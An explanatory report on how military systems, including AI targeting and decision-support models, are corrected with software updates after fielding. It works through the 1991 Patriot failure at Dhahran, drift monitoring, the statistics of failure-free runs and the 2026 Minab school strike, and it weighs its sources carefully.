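# Correcting military AI with software updates after deployment, and why combat makes it hard

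## What a post-deployment update is and what it is expected to correct

A post-deployment update is any change to the software of a military system after it has been fielded, meaning delivered to the units that will use it. The system may be a guided weapon, an aircraft, or a decision-support system, which is software that recommends, ranks or summarises for a human who decides. Armed forces have made such changes for decades. They matter more now because many newer systems contain a learned model, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, and nobody can list in advance everything such a model will get wrong. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that a US presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, required that people be able to monitor the outcomes of AI systems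 and take corrective action.

### What an update can change

The word "update" covers changes to four different things: code, learned models, data files and settings.

From late 2023, Houthi forces in Yemen fired missiles and drones at merchant ships and US warships in the Red Sea. The American destroyers there run Aegis, a combat system that connects a ship's radar, computers and missiles. By March 2024, some of the ships had new software that helped them counter drones, and a rear admiral called the results very successful, according to Navy Times' *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (2024). He credited an investment the Navy had made several years earlier, so the quick update depended on preparation that began before the attacks.

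A learned model is a large collection of numbers, which training adjusts until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. If the model mistakes a tractor for a tank, developers have to retrain it with more or different examples, because there is no faulty line of code to rewrite. Retraining may also change its answers on images that it used to get right. Ukrainian drone makers keep retraining manageable by training small models on small datasets. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, these models run on cheap chips, and the makers can retrain them quickly as the battlefield changes.

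Data files hold reference information that the code looks up. Defense News' *The US Air Force sent F-35s to defend NATO* (2023) describes an update to such data. In early 2022, American F-35 fighters flew along NATO's eastern flank, recording the emissions of Russian air defences. One jet did not identify an SA-20, a Russian surface-to-air missile system, although intelligence had placed one there. The wing's commander suspected a war reserve mode, a way of operating that a military avoids in peacetime so that opponents cannot record it. The aircraft flagged the unknown object, and personnel updated the data and loaded it back into the jet. NATO aircraft could then recognise and locate the system.

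Settings are choices the software already offers its operators. In November 2024 the destroyer USS Stockdale came under Houthi attack in the Bab al-Mandeb Strait. In the six to nine hours before it went into danger, its crew used analysis from a naval centre in San Diego at least three times to adjust the radar and their own tactics, a US vice admiral said in Defense One's *Shore-based analysts help US warships fine-tune for imminent Red Sea combat* (2025).

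These changes carry very different risks. A new radar setting normally stays within a range that the designers foresaw, whereas retraining can change a model's behaviour in almost any way. How quickly one kind of change can be made is therefore weak evidence about the other. The fast American cases from the Red Sea and eastern Europe involved changes to code, data and settings, while most of the evidence that learned models can be repaired quickly comes from small Ukrainian drones.

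### The systems that receive updates

The type of system determines who can notice an error and where the fix must be installed. Expendable munitions and drones fly only once. *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that one Ukrainian company now adds AI image recognition to first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through the drone's own camera. If an expendable drone hits the wrong vehicle, an update can only go into drones still in storage or production, and much of the evidence about the failure may have been destroyed in the explosion.

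Crewed and reusable platforms, such as an F-35 or an Aegis destroyer, return from missions or at least stay in contact. They keep recordings, and their crews can notice odd behaviour, work around it and install a fix. But there are few of them, and a bad update to a destroyer's combat system puts several hundred people at risk at once.

The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, is the leading American example of a networked decision-support system. It combines feeds from many sensors and helps military staffs find and select targets. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a formal program of record, which gives it a settled place in the budget. The United States used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets during the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what was possible before, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Because many headquarters share such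 software, one repair, good or bad, can reach all of them at once.

### The errors an update is supposed to fix

A coding fault is a mistake in the written instructions, such as one that makes a timer slowly lose accuracy or makes two programs interpret the same message differently. Once engineers can reproduce the fault, they can usually find its cause and show that the repair removes it. Updates work best for this kind of error, at least in principle.

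A model error is a wrong answer from code that runs as its programmers intended. Such errors are measured as a rate. For example, *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* contains older test figures in which the system identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Those figures do not describe Maven in 2026. Retraining can raise the percentage of correct identifications but does not bring it to 100, and no engineer can certify that a particular mistake will never recur.

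Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it encounters in use. Maven's early training images came heavily from deserts, and its success rate fell in other terrain. Ukrainian developers say drone guidance still reacts differently depending on weather, visibility and electromagnetic interference, according to The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*. Pentagon testers worry about the same problem, which they call drift, and 2023 slides from the NDIA, a US defence-industry association, list monitoring deployed models for drift among the tasks of weapons testing. A model that passed every test in June may do badly in December because its surroundings have changed, even though the model has not. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* notes that people have to modify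 and train drone models to work in new or complex environments. An army that moves to a new front may therefore need an update before anything has visibly gone wrong.

Enemy countermeasures are the fourth source of error. The SA-20's unfamiliar mode may have been one, and camouflage and decoys are others. A countermeasure affects a learned model the way distribution shift does, because the enemy deliberately shows it something absent from its training data. Unlike winter, though, an enemy reacts to a retrained model. CSIS therefore describes target recognition in Ukraine as needing continuous updates with real-world data. The AI-enabled Hornet drones that Ukraine now launches at targets over 100 miles away learned from thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment, according to a weapons expert cited in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*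 (Teslova, 2026). That footage becomes less useful whenever the Russians change how the equipment looks.

Knowing the source of an error is not enough to decide what to change. The Air Force responded to a possible enemy countermeasure with a new data file, the Navy responded to drones with new code, and a crew can sometimes work around a coding fault by changing a setting until the code is repaired. People looking for a quick fix will prefer the change that needs the least testing, even if it leaves the underlying fault in place.

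### Correction time

What matters to the people who use a system, and to those near its targets, is the interval between the first occurrence of an error and a working fix on the affected systems. That interval is the correction time, and it has six parts:

correction time = detection + diagnosis and repair + testing + approval + delivery + installation

Detection starts when the error first occurs, even if nobody notices it. A missile's failure to hit a drone is obvious at once, but a decision-support system may rank the wrong building too high for weeks before anyone notices. Diagnosis and repair mean finding the cause and changing the code, model, data or setting. Testing has to establish that the fix works and that it has done no other harm. Regression tests check whether a change has broken something that worked before. *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing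 Dilemma* (Schmidt, Guertin and Robert) describes the accidental introduction of new bugs through updates as a known problem and calls for every code change to trigger regression checks automatically. Approval covers the permissions a changed system needs, including cybersecurity approval and, in some cases, legal review of the weapon. Delivery moves the update to the unit, and installation puts it on the machine and confirms that it runs.

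Some of these steps can overlap. Automated tests can run while programmers are still working on the repair, as Schmidt and colleagues propose. Officials can examine test results as they come in, and a unit can receive the package early and hold it until permission arrives. But an error has to be detected before anyone can diagnose it, and the last round of tests has to use the version that will go into service. When steps overlap, adding up the time for each one overstates the delay. The actual delay is the time taken by the longest chain of steps that must follow one another.

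In a hypothetical update, detection takes 2 days, diagnosis and repair 5, testing 6, approval 3, and delivery and installation 1 each, for a total of 18 days. If 4 of the 6 days of testing run alongside the repair, the total falls to 14 days. If detection takes 40 days instead of 2, the original 18-day total rises to 56.

That last change is realistic. After the first Red Sea engagement, the Navy needed about 40 days to retrieve and analyse a ship's data. By January 2025 it needed 48 hours, plus a few more for final checks, according to Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, the head of Naval Surface Forces, quoted by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance. This is an impressive gain, but it covers only detection and the first part of diagnosis. Once those steps take two days, shortening them further saves little, and the remaining delay comes from repair, testing, approval and delivery.

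Other published figures need the same care. The Navy used its Red Sea feedback loop 55 times in 15 months, or about once every eight days, according to Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025). That count includes advice on tactics as well as software updates, so it does not mean 55 software repairs. Lockheed Martin (2025), the maker of Aegis, described going from a mission need to a certified update "in a matter of days" in a sponsored post on a defence news site. That period excludes the time taken to identify the need, and the company was describing small changes. The promise in Lockheed Martin's *Aegis Leads the Way* that production times will fall from days to hours is a seller's forecast.

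### The case for relying on updates, and the doubt

Advocates of fast updating usually speak of software-defined warfare, the idea that code more than hardware now determines what a force can do and how quickly it adapts. McNamara, Modigliani and Nurkin (2025) make the fullest case for it in *Atlantic Council Commission on Software-Defined Warfare*. They argue that American industry cannot currently produce weapons at the rate a major war would demand, and that the Pentagon's purchasing system suits hardware that changes slowly. Better software can improve the equipment that forces already own, but the Pentagon lacks department-wide processes for updating it quickly enough to match threats. *The Pentagon's software-hardware tug of war* (2025), Axios' coverage of the commission, said that the United States would fight a war with China in 2027 with what it has now, and that the side that updates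 its code faster and shares information more accurately will sway the outcome. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 also favours speed.

The commission's members included the head of Lockheed Martin and executives of several firms that sell military software and drones, so it was not a disinterested body. But the argument does not depend on them. Schmidt and colleagues, who argue strongly for more testing, agree that forces should be able to reprogram weapons in hours, days or weeks, rather than the decades that older development cycles took, because no test fully anticipates a clever opponent. The Pentagon's research and engineering office, USD(R&E), gives a more technical reason. Testers can normally try a system at selected points and infer its behaviour in between, but for machine learning they lack a theory that would justify the inference. Testing before fielding therefore cannot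 be complete, and assessment has to continue afterwards. If that is right, forces need to be able to correct a fielded model, however good the original testing was.

Volunteers began Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management software, in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas, and it grew one application at a time as new needs arose in the war. Nobody could have specified all of it at the start. According to CSIS, Russian military theorists now name it as a Ukrainian advantage. Delta's history is good evidence that software improves through use, but weaker evidence that its errors do little harm before they are fixed.

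The doubt is about what happens before the correction arrives. A weapon's error may kill people in that time, whereas a fault in a phone does no more than annoy most customers. At Dhahran in 1991, people died because corrected software reached a Patriot missile battery a day too late. Even a quick correction can be slow compared with the pace of fighting. A force striking 1,000 targets a day could strike 2,000 while analysts spent two days retrieving and studying the data from the first mistake. Lockheed Martin concedes that when sailors face an incoming missile "you cannot afford to be in a beta test". In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (2025), Schmidt and Guertin, the Pentagon's last two directors of operational testing, expect that without independent trials some critical flaws will surface only in combat. They still favour frequent updates, provided that each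 one is controlled and reversible. They and Robert reject a culture of "field it fast and fix it later", which they think invites disaster.

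## The Patriot failure at Dhahran in 1991

On the evening of 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a warehouse near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, that the US Army was using as a barracks. It killed 28 soldiers and injured about 100. Two batteries of Patriot, an American surface-to-air missile system, were in range. One was out of service, and the other, Alpha Battery, did not fire because its radar did not track the Scud. The cause was apparently a software problem, according to the Department of Defense's *Iraq's Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm*. The Army had already written a fix, but it did not reach Dhahran until the next day.

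The main source for the case is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. Patriot ran conventional software with no learned model, so the case does not show how hard a learned model is to repair. It is useful for studying the other steps of a wartime correction, most of which have known dates.

### How the clock error grew

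Patriot's designers expected it to fight Soviet aircraft flying at up to about Mach 2 in Europe, and to run for only a few hours at one site before moving. In the Gulf, it guarded airfields and ports from fixed positions against missiles flying at about Mach 5. The Army had planned further anti-missile tests for August or September 1990. It sent the unit chosen for them to Saudi Arabia instead, as the unit's commander recalled in the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Scud Buster* (2021).

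When the radar picked up an object that resembled a Scud, Patriot's computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. It then processed radar signals only from a zone around that position, called the range gate. Finding the object inside the gate confirmed that it was a Scud. If the gate was empty, the computer treated the first detection as a false alarm (Saǧlam, *Deadly Round-Off Error*, 2016), and the crew saw nothing to shoot at.

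The prediction needed the time in seconds, but Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To convert the count, the computer multiplied it by 0.1. That number has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer's 24-bit registers could hold only its first digits. The published errors fit a value cut off after 23 binary places, as the computer scientist Robert Skeel showed in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, an article of July 1992:

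stored value = 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰) ≈ 0.0999999046

The shortfall is about one part in a million. Over an hour it comes to 3,600 × 2⁻²⁰, or 0.0034 seconds, and over 100 hours to 0.3433 seconds. A Scud travels several hundred metres in that time. GAO calculated how far the error would move the range gate away from the target:

| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
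|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The last column assumes that the shift grows in proportion to running time, based on Israeli data that showed a shift of 20 percent after 8 hours, or 2.5 percent an hour. Patriot officials told GAO that the system will not track a Scud once the shift reaches 50 percent. At that rate, this takes about 20 hours, and Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

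The distances in the table do not quite match the Scud speed given in the text of GAO's report. A shift of 687 metres in 0.3433 seconds implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. The text gives 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,676 metres per second, which would produce a shift of about 575 metres. The discrepancy does not affect the 20-hour limit, which comes from the measured percentages and not from an assumed speed.

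On these figures, Alpha Battery had been unable to track a Scud for at least 80 hours before the attack. Iraq fired two Scuds at Dhahran in that period, early on 23 February, but neither was a fair test of the battery. One was on a course that threatened nothing, so the Patriots did not engage it, and the other broke up in flight, according to the Department of Defense.

### An incomplete earlier change

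GAO attributed the failure to the loss of precision in converting the time, but Skeel saw that this could not be the whole explanation. Tracking depends on the interval between two radar pulses, so the computer subtracts one time from another. If both times have the same proportional error, nearly all of the error cancels. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error would be about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves about two millimetres.

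After further inquiries, Skeel reported that an earlier software change had introduced the mismatch. When the Army took Patriot to the Gulf, programmers modified the software several times to cope with fast missiles, and one modification added a more accurate routine for converting the clock time. The program needed this routine in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The computer was therefore subtracting a time from the old conversion from a time produced by the new one. If t₁ and t₂ are the true times of the two pulses, in seconds since the last restart, the calculated interval was

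t₂ − t₁ × (1 − 2⁻²⁰) = (t₂ − t₁) + t₁ × 2⁻²⁰

The timing error grew for as long as the computer ran, reaching 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours. It did no harm as long as it affected both times in the same way. Making only one of the times more accurate sent the range gate off target.

GAO mentions no such earlier change, and Skeel does not name the people who told him about it, but his account fits the evidence better. The Israelis measured a gate that drifted with running time, which mixed conversions would cause and matching ones would not. If he is right, a later update had to remove a fault that an earlier one had introduced. Haste may have contributed. Saǧlam cites the commander of the US Patriot crews in Israel, who said that changes made in two weeks during the war would normally have taken two years.

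After the war, the Army ran an endurance test to check that long running times caused no other problems. If it had run a similar test on each wartime version, leaving the system on for a full day and then giving it a simulated Scud to track, it would probably have found the drift.

### Fifteen days from the Israeli data to Dhahran

The Army was poorly equipped to detect the error itself. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders decided against using portable ones because they believed a recorder could cause an unexpected shutdown. The worry had some basis, since according to Saǧlam a malfunction had once appeared right after someone plugged in a recorder. Saǧlam also counts only 14 recorders for the 26 batteries in Saudi Arabia and Israel. Hildreth (1992) notes in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* that crews could print some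 tracking data, but only by pressing a button at the moment of the engagement. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and they gave the warning about the error.

The shortage of data also hampered the investigation. Officials first said that no Patriot fired because the Scud had tumbled, or because of the path of its debris and the location of the warehouse. Army investigators later concluded that the software fault was the most likely cause but said nobody would ever know the exact reason for certain, according to The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), which drew on internal Army documents.

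The Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, received the Israeli data on 11 February 1991. It confirmed a loss of accuracy, changed the software and released the new version on 16 February. GAO does not divide those five days between diagnosis, repair, testing and approval. The software arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, so the correction-time formula gives:

15 days = 5 (diagnosis, repair, testing and approval) + 10 (delivery)

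Installation would have added an hour or two. The total excludes the time taken to detect the fault, because the published accounts do not establish when a range gate first drifted too far. If Skeel is right, the fault could date from any of the changes the project office began making in August 1990, and the full correction time could have been months.

Delivery took ten days, twice as long as all the engineering. Army officials told GAO that arranging air and ground transport in wartime caused the delay. According to Saǧlam, who relies on a June 1991 *Aviation Week* article, the tapes carrying the software did not have the highest delivery priority, and they left the United States on 23 February, reached Riyadh on the 24th and arrived in Dhahran on the 26th. Seven of the ten days had passed before the tapes left the country.

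The change probably got low priority because the Army did not consider the fault serious. According to The Seattle Times, an internal memo of 20 February listed the change among a series of improvements, and the program office later said it had attached no significance to the change because it had seen no related tracking problems before. So few recorders were in use that the lack of earlier reports was poor evidence that the fault was harmless.

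Even if the software had arrived promptly, commanders would still have had to decide when to install it. The project office modified Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and each installation required shutting the system down for at least one to two hours. A battery that installed every version would have spent at least 6 to 12 hours without protection, and a Scud could arrive during any shutdown. On 16 February, the day the corrected version was released, a Scud hit the port of Al Jubayl while the local Patriot battery was undergoing maintenance. It landed in the water about 500 feet from ammunition stored on a pier, according to the Department of Defense.

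### The warning and the reboot

Crews could have avoided the failure without the new software by restarting the system regularly. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Restarting every eight hours would have kept the shift at or below 20 percent, with less than five minutes of downtime a day. A battalion with several batteries could have restarted them one at a time.

On 21 February the project office told Patriot users in a message that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way, without defining a very long run time. Officials already knew that the range gate shifted by 20 percent in 8 hours, but GAO found that they never calculated that it would shift by 50 percent in 20. They thought the Israeli experience was unusual and presumed that no crew would run a battery long enough to lose a target. The Seattle Times reported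 instead that the Army sent no alert at all, but in both accounts no one told the crews when to restart.

By the time the fault became visible, the crew had too little time to reboot. The commander of Alpha Battery's battalion, watching a monitor in his bunker, grew worried when the Scud was about 20 miles from the air base and Alpha's radar still was not tracking it. At the speed GAO gives, the missile would cover that distance in about 19 seconds, while a reboot would have taken at least 60.

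A working radar would have given Alpha Battery a chance to fire, but no assurance of a hit. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reports strong evidence of a destroyed target in only about 9 percent of Patriot engagements in the war, and weaker evidence in another 16 percent. The late update deprived the soldiers of a possible defence, but the 28 who died might have been killed even if it had arrived in time.

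Another Patriot fault in the same war had a better outcome. In the first week, stray signals from American radars, aircraft and jamming equipment caused batteries to detect missiles that did not exist and launch 22 or 24 interceptors at them. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* found no such engagements after 23 January, presumably because of software changes and makeshift shrouds that covered the backs of the radars. Units also switched from automatic to manual firing, so the software changes were not solely responsible for the improvement. Units could use shrouds and manual firing on the spot because they knew they had a problem. A reboot would have been a similar measure at Dhahran, but the unit there did not know it had a problem.

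### What carries over to AI

The Patriot error was much easier to repair than an error in a learned model would be. GAO traced the inaccuracy to particular machine instructions and checked the Army's correction by redoing the key calculations. The same arithmetic gives the error for any running time, so the Army could have told crews in advance when tracking would fail. No such formula predicts a learned model's next mistake, and the five days between the Israeli data and the new Patriot software don't indicate how long retraining takes.

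Rebooting worked for Patriot because the error built up in a clock, which a restart set to zero. It would not help a learned model, because the model's errors come from numbers fixed in training, which a restart does not change. Crews would need another stopgap, such as keeping the model away from the conditions in which it fails, and they could do that only if someone knew what those conditions were.

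Even in conventional software, a verified fix removes only the fault it addresses. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reported that the military spent $3 billion on Patriot's missile and tracking technologies after 1991, yet the system still shot down two allied jets in 2003.

The other difficulties at Dhahran had little to do with the type of software. The Army used Patriot against targets and for lengths of time that its designers had not planned for. The same decision would expose a learned model to distribution shift. The crew could see no sign that the battery was failing, and the engineers who could have recognised the problem had almost no recordings from American units. The engineers also relied on an assumption about how crews ran the system when they could have asked. A data link could now replace the tapes and save most of the ten days,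 if the link was working. Someone would still have to recognise that the fix was urgent, and a commander would have to accept the shutdown needed to install it.

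## Finding errors during combat

To notice a system's mistake, someone needs a record of what the system sensed and did, and needs to know what was really there. This information then has to reach developers who can change the system. In combat, any of these may be missing. In the Dhahran case, the warning came from Israeli recordings because American crews had hardly used their own recorders.

### Getting the recordings out

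The explosion usually destroys an expendable drone's stored data, but its pilot can record the video it sends back. Jamming can cut that video link, and one reason to add image recognition to such a drone is to let it finish an attack after this happens. The model then steers the drone for the last seconds while nobody receives the video. The surviving footage therefore comes mostly from flights with a good link, and developers have the least footage of the conditions in which the model works alone. An error rate measured on the surviving footage may be too low, and collecting more footage of the same kind will not correct it.

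Reusable systems can bring their recordings back, but the files may be too large to send. Suppose an aircraft's sensors produce 20 gigabytes an hour and its unit can spare a link of one megabit per second. Twenty gigabytes is 160,000 megabits, so an hour of recording would take about 44 hours to transmit, and longer if the link were jammed or the unit had to keep radio silence. The unit could send the data out on a drive instead, but the drive would have to wait for transport.

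Engineers can send less data by choosing only the clips on which the model had low confidence. These clips are useful for training, but they leave out the model's confident mistakes, which users are more likely to have acted on. In the same example, a random 1 percent of all clips would take about 27 minutes to send. This sample would give a fairer estimate of how often the model is wrong, if someone could work out the right answers.

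Secrecy is another obstacle. Recordings can reveal what a sensor can detect, so forces classify them, and developers without the right clearance cannot open them. Palantir, which makes Maven, has former senior officers with high-level clearances working inside the Florida headquarters of US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East. Their job is to keep the software working in secure military environments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). A small drone company would find it hard to place cleared staff inside a military headquarters.

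Clearances do not help if a command withholds the information. Cohen (2026), in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports complaints from unnamed sources that the Pentagon and Centcom had restricted even basic information about the Iran war. The military branches had typically shared such details with one another. If officers in another branch cannot see what went wrong, a contractor's engineers are unlikely to either.

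### Finding out what was really there

After a strike, analysts carry out a battle damage assessment. In the American procedure that Cohen describes, the first two stages cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target. In the third, analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to reach a fuller judgment. Cloud or smoke can delay the assessment, and a burnt decoy may look much like a burnt missile launcher.

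The more serious difficulty is that confirming a strike hit its intended target doesn't show that the target was the right one. Suppose a model labels a civilian lorry as a missile launcher and an officer approves the strike. The missile hits, and an image taken afterwards shows a wrecked vehicle at the right coordinates. An analyst with no other information records that a launcher was destroyed. If developers later use that record for training, the picture of the lorry will be labelled "launcher", and retraining will teach the model to repeat its mistake with more confidence.

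Even a modest number of such cases distorts the statistics. If 80 of 100 strikes on recommended targets were correct, and assessments exposed only 5 of the 20 errors, the records would show 95 successes. The system would appear to be 95 percent accurate instead of 80 percent, and 15 of the 95 examples labelled as correct, or about 16 percent, would be wrong. One safeguard is to accept a combat image for training only when evidence that did not come from the model supports the label.

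The records also contain little information about targets that a system overlooked. If the system fails to flag a real launcher, no strike or damage assessment follows, and forces may discover the launcher only when it fires. It is therefore hard to tell from combat data how many of the real targets the system found, even if the data show how many of its recommendations were right.

Careful checking takes a lot of labour. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces had struck 13,000 targets in Iran by the one-month mark. If a thorough assessment took one analyst four hours, assessing all 13,000 would take 200 analysts a month of 60-hour weeks. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, regardless of whether a human or a machine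 made the decision. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody had challenged. He warned that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can make the same kind of error happen faster.

### Monitoring for drift

Drift monitors are meant to give some warning of errors when the true answers are unknown. During testing, developers store a statistical summary of the model's inputs, such as the brightness of images or the sizes of objects. They can also summarise its confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that the model attaches to each answer. In the field, software computes the same summary for the latest few hundred cases and raises an alarm if the two summaries differ by more than a set amount.

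One common measure of the difference is the population stability index. It divides the cases into bands and adds up a term for each band, where *t* is the band's share of cases in testing and *f* its share in the field:

index = sum of (f − t) × ln(f / t)

In this invented example, a model has become less confident since its tests:

| Confidence | Share in testing | Share in the field | Contribution to the index |
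|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 70% | 50% | 0.067 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| Below 0.7 | 10% | 25% | 0.137 |

The index is about 0.22. Banks use the same measure in credit scoring, where a rule of thumb treats values between 0.1 and 0.25 as a moderate shift worth investigating. The summary is only a few numbers, so it can be sent over a link that would take days to transmit the recordings.

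A monitor of this kind can detect snow on the ground, a damaged camera or a type of vehicle that never appeared in testing. But it detects changes in the data, and these don't always cause mistakes. A model may work well in snow, and a unit that gets repeated false alarms will start to ignore them. Small samples also cause false alarms. With three bands and only 20 cases, chance alone would produce an average index of roughly 0.1.

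The errors that a drift monitor misses are more worrying. If a model confused two vehicles during its tests and the testers did not notice, the field data will match the test data and the monitor will not raise an alarm. The same happens if the enemy starts moving missiles in ordinary lorries, because the pictures look the same as before even though the right answer has changed. A good decoy has the features the model was trained to recognise, so the model's confidence stays high. A handful of dangerous mistakes among thousands of routine cases also barely changes an average. The absence of a drift alarm is therefore poor evidence that the model is right, although an alarm is still a reason to examine some cases by hand.

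### What a run without failures proves

Users naturally begin to trust a system that has worked every time. How much a clean record proves depends on its length. If a system fails in a fraction *p* of uses, and each use is independent of the others, the chance of *n* uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

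(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0.

| Uses without a failure | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Thirty uses without a failure are thus compatible with a system that fails almost one time in ten. If the failure rate were any higher, such a run would have had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring. This does not mean that the rate is probably that high. The same arithmetic applies to planned tests, but testers can choose how many trials to run. In a war, a unit may fire an expensive missile only a few dozen times.

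The formula also assumes independent trials of an unchanged model, which combat rarely provides. Thirty sightings of the same vehicle on the same afternoon may be worth little more than one independent trial. Retraining produces a different model, whose clean record starts from zero, so a force that retrains every week will never have more than a week of combat evidence about the version it is using.

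Above all, the formula assumes that someone notices every failure. If users notice only a quarter of them, as in the example of the 100 strikes, 30 uses with no reported failure are consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 38 percent. A large number of uses therefore does not solve the problem for a system such as Maven. If analysts had verified all 13,000 targets in Iran and found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 0.02 percent. Without that verification, the absence of reported errors is only weak evidence that the error rate is low.

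Statistics cannot determine what failure rate is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, point out that governments have not agreed on tolerable levels of risk for AI, and argue that AI companies have set their own, weaker standards instead. Unless a force sets a maximum failure rate beforehand, nobody can say whether a given number of uses without a failure is enough, or how many failures should trigger a correction.

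### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war in Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March, but O'Connor reported that it had still not released its findings by 26 November. Most of what is known about the inquiry comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

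Their accounts agree that the data was out of date. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main US intelligence database still listed the site as a Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had its own entrances. A 2018 image shows painted walls and a football pitch. One American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. If that account is right, someone had detected the error more than six years before the strike, but the information never reached the people choosing targets.

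Some reported details are inconsistent. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. Such imagery would date from about 2019, when the walls and the pitch were already there. Either the images were older than reported, or they showed the walls and the pitch and nobody recognised a school. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that much of the data behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and had not reached every fixed site before the attack began.

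What the software did is less clear. CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform included alerts that old information needed checking, and that commanders set them aside to save time. Officials told Bloomberg, whose investigation the Los Angeles Times published, that some Centcom staff relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why staff expected this. Both accounts could be true, since the alerts may have appeared in one program while staff were relying on another, but CNN's suggests that people overrode a warning and Bloomberg's that they assumed a check existed. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

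Officials also blamed decisions unrelated to software. The demand for an overwhelming first day left little time to finalise targets, and staff used Maven to complete work on target lists in minutes instead of hours. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the Minab site, although the officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts. United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target.

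None of this shows that an AI model made a mistake. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. A person working from the same database without Maven might have chosen the same target. Until the findings are public, no one can judge from the strike how reliable Maven's AI is.

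Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the school strike, and analysts finished the first two stages of the damage assessment within a week. But nobody had ordered the third stage by early July, according to Cohen. Centcom let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although his sources thought it could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. But a US official told him that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that it took longer because the failures went back years. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited people familiar with the matter as saying that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said only that the investigation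 was continuing.

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures for missed errors or false alarms. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April, also anticipates that AI will compare data from several sources to confirm it, but warns against relying on AI output without human oversight. It is unclear whether the revision reflects lessons from Iran, according to another Bloomberg report, carried by NDTV. Such checks could expose a conflict between two records only if the software can reach both. The analyst's 2019 note was in a system not connected to the main database, and no public account says whether the two have since been connected.

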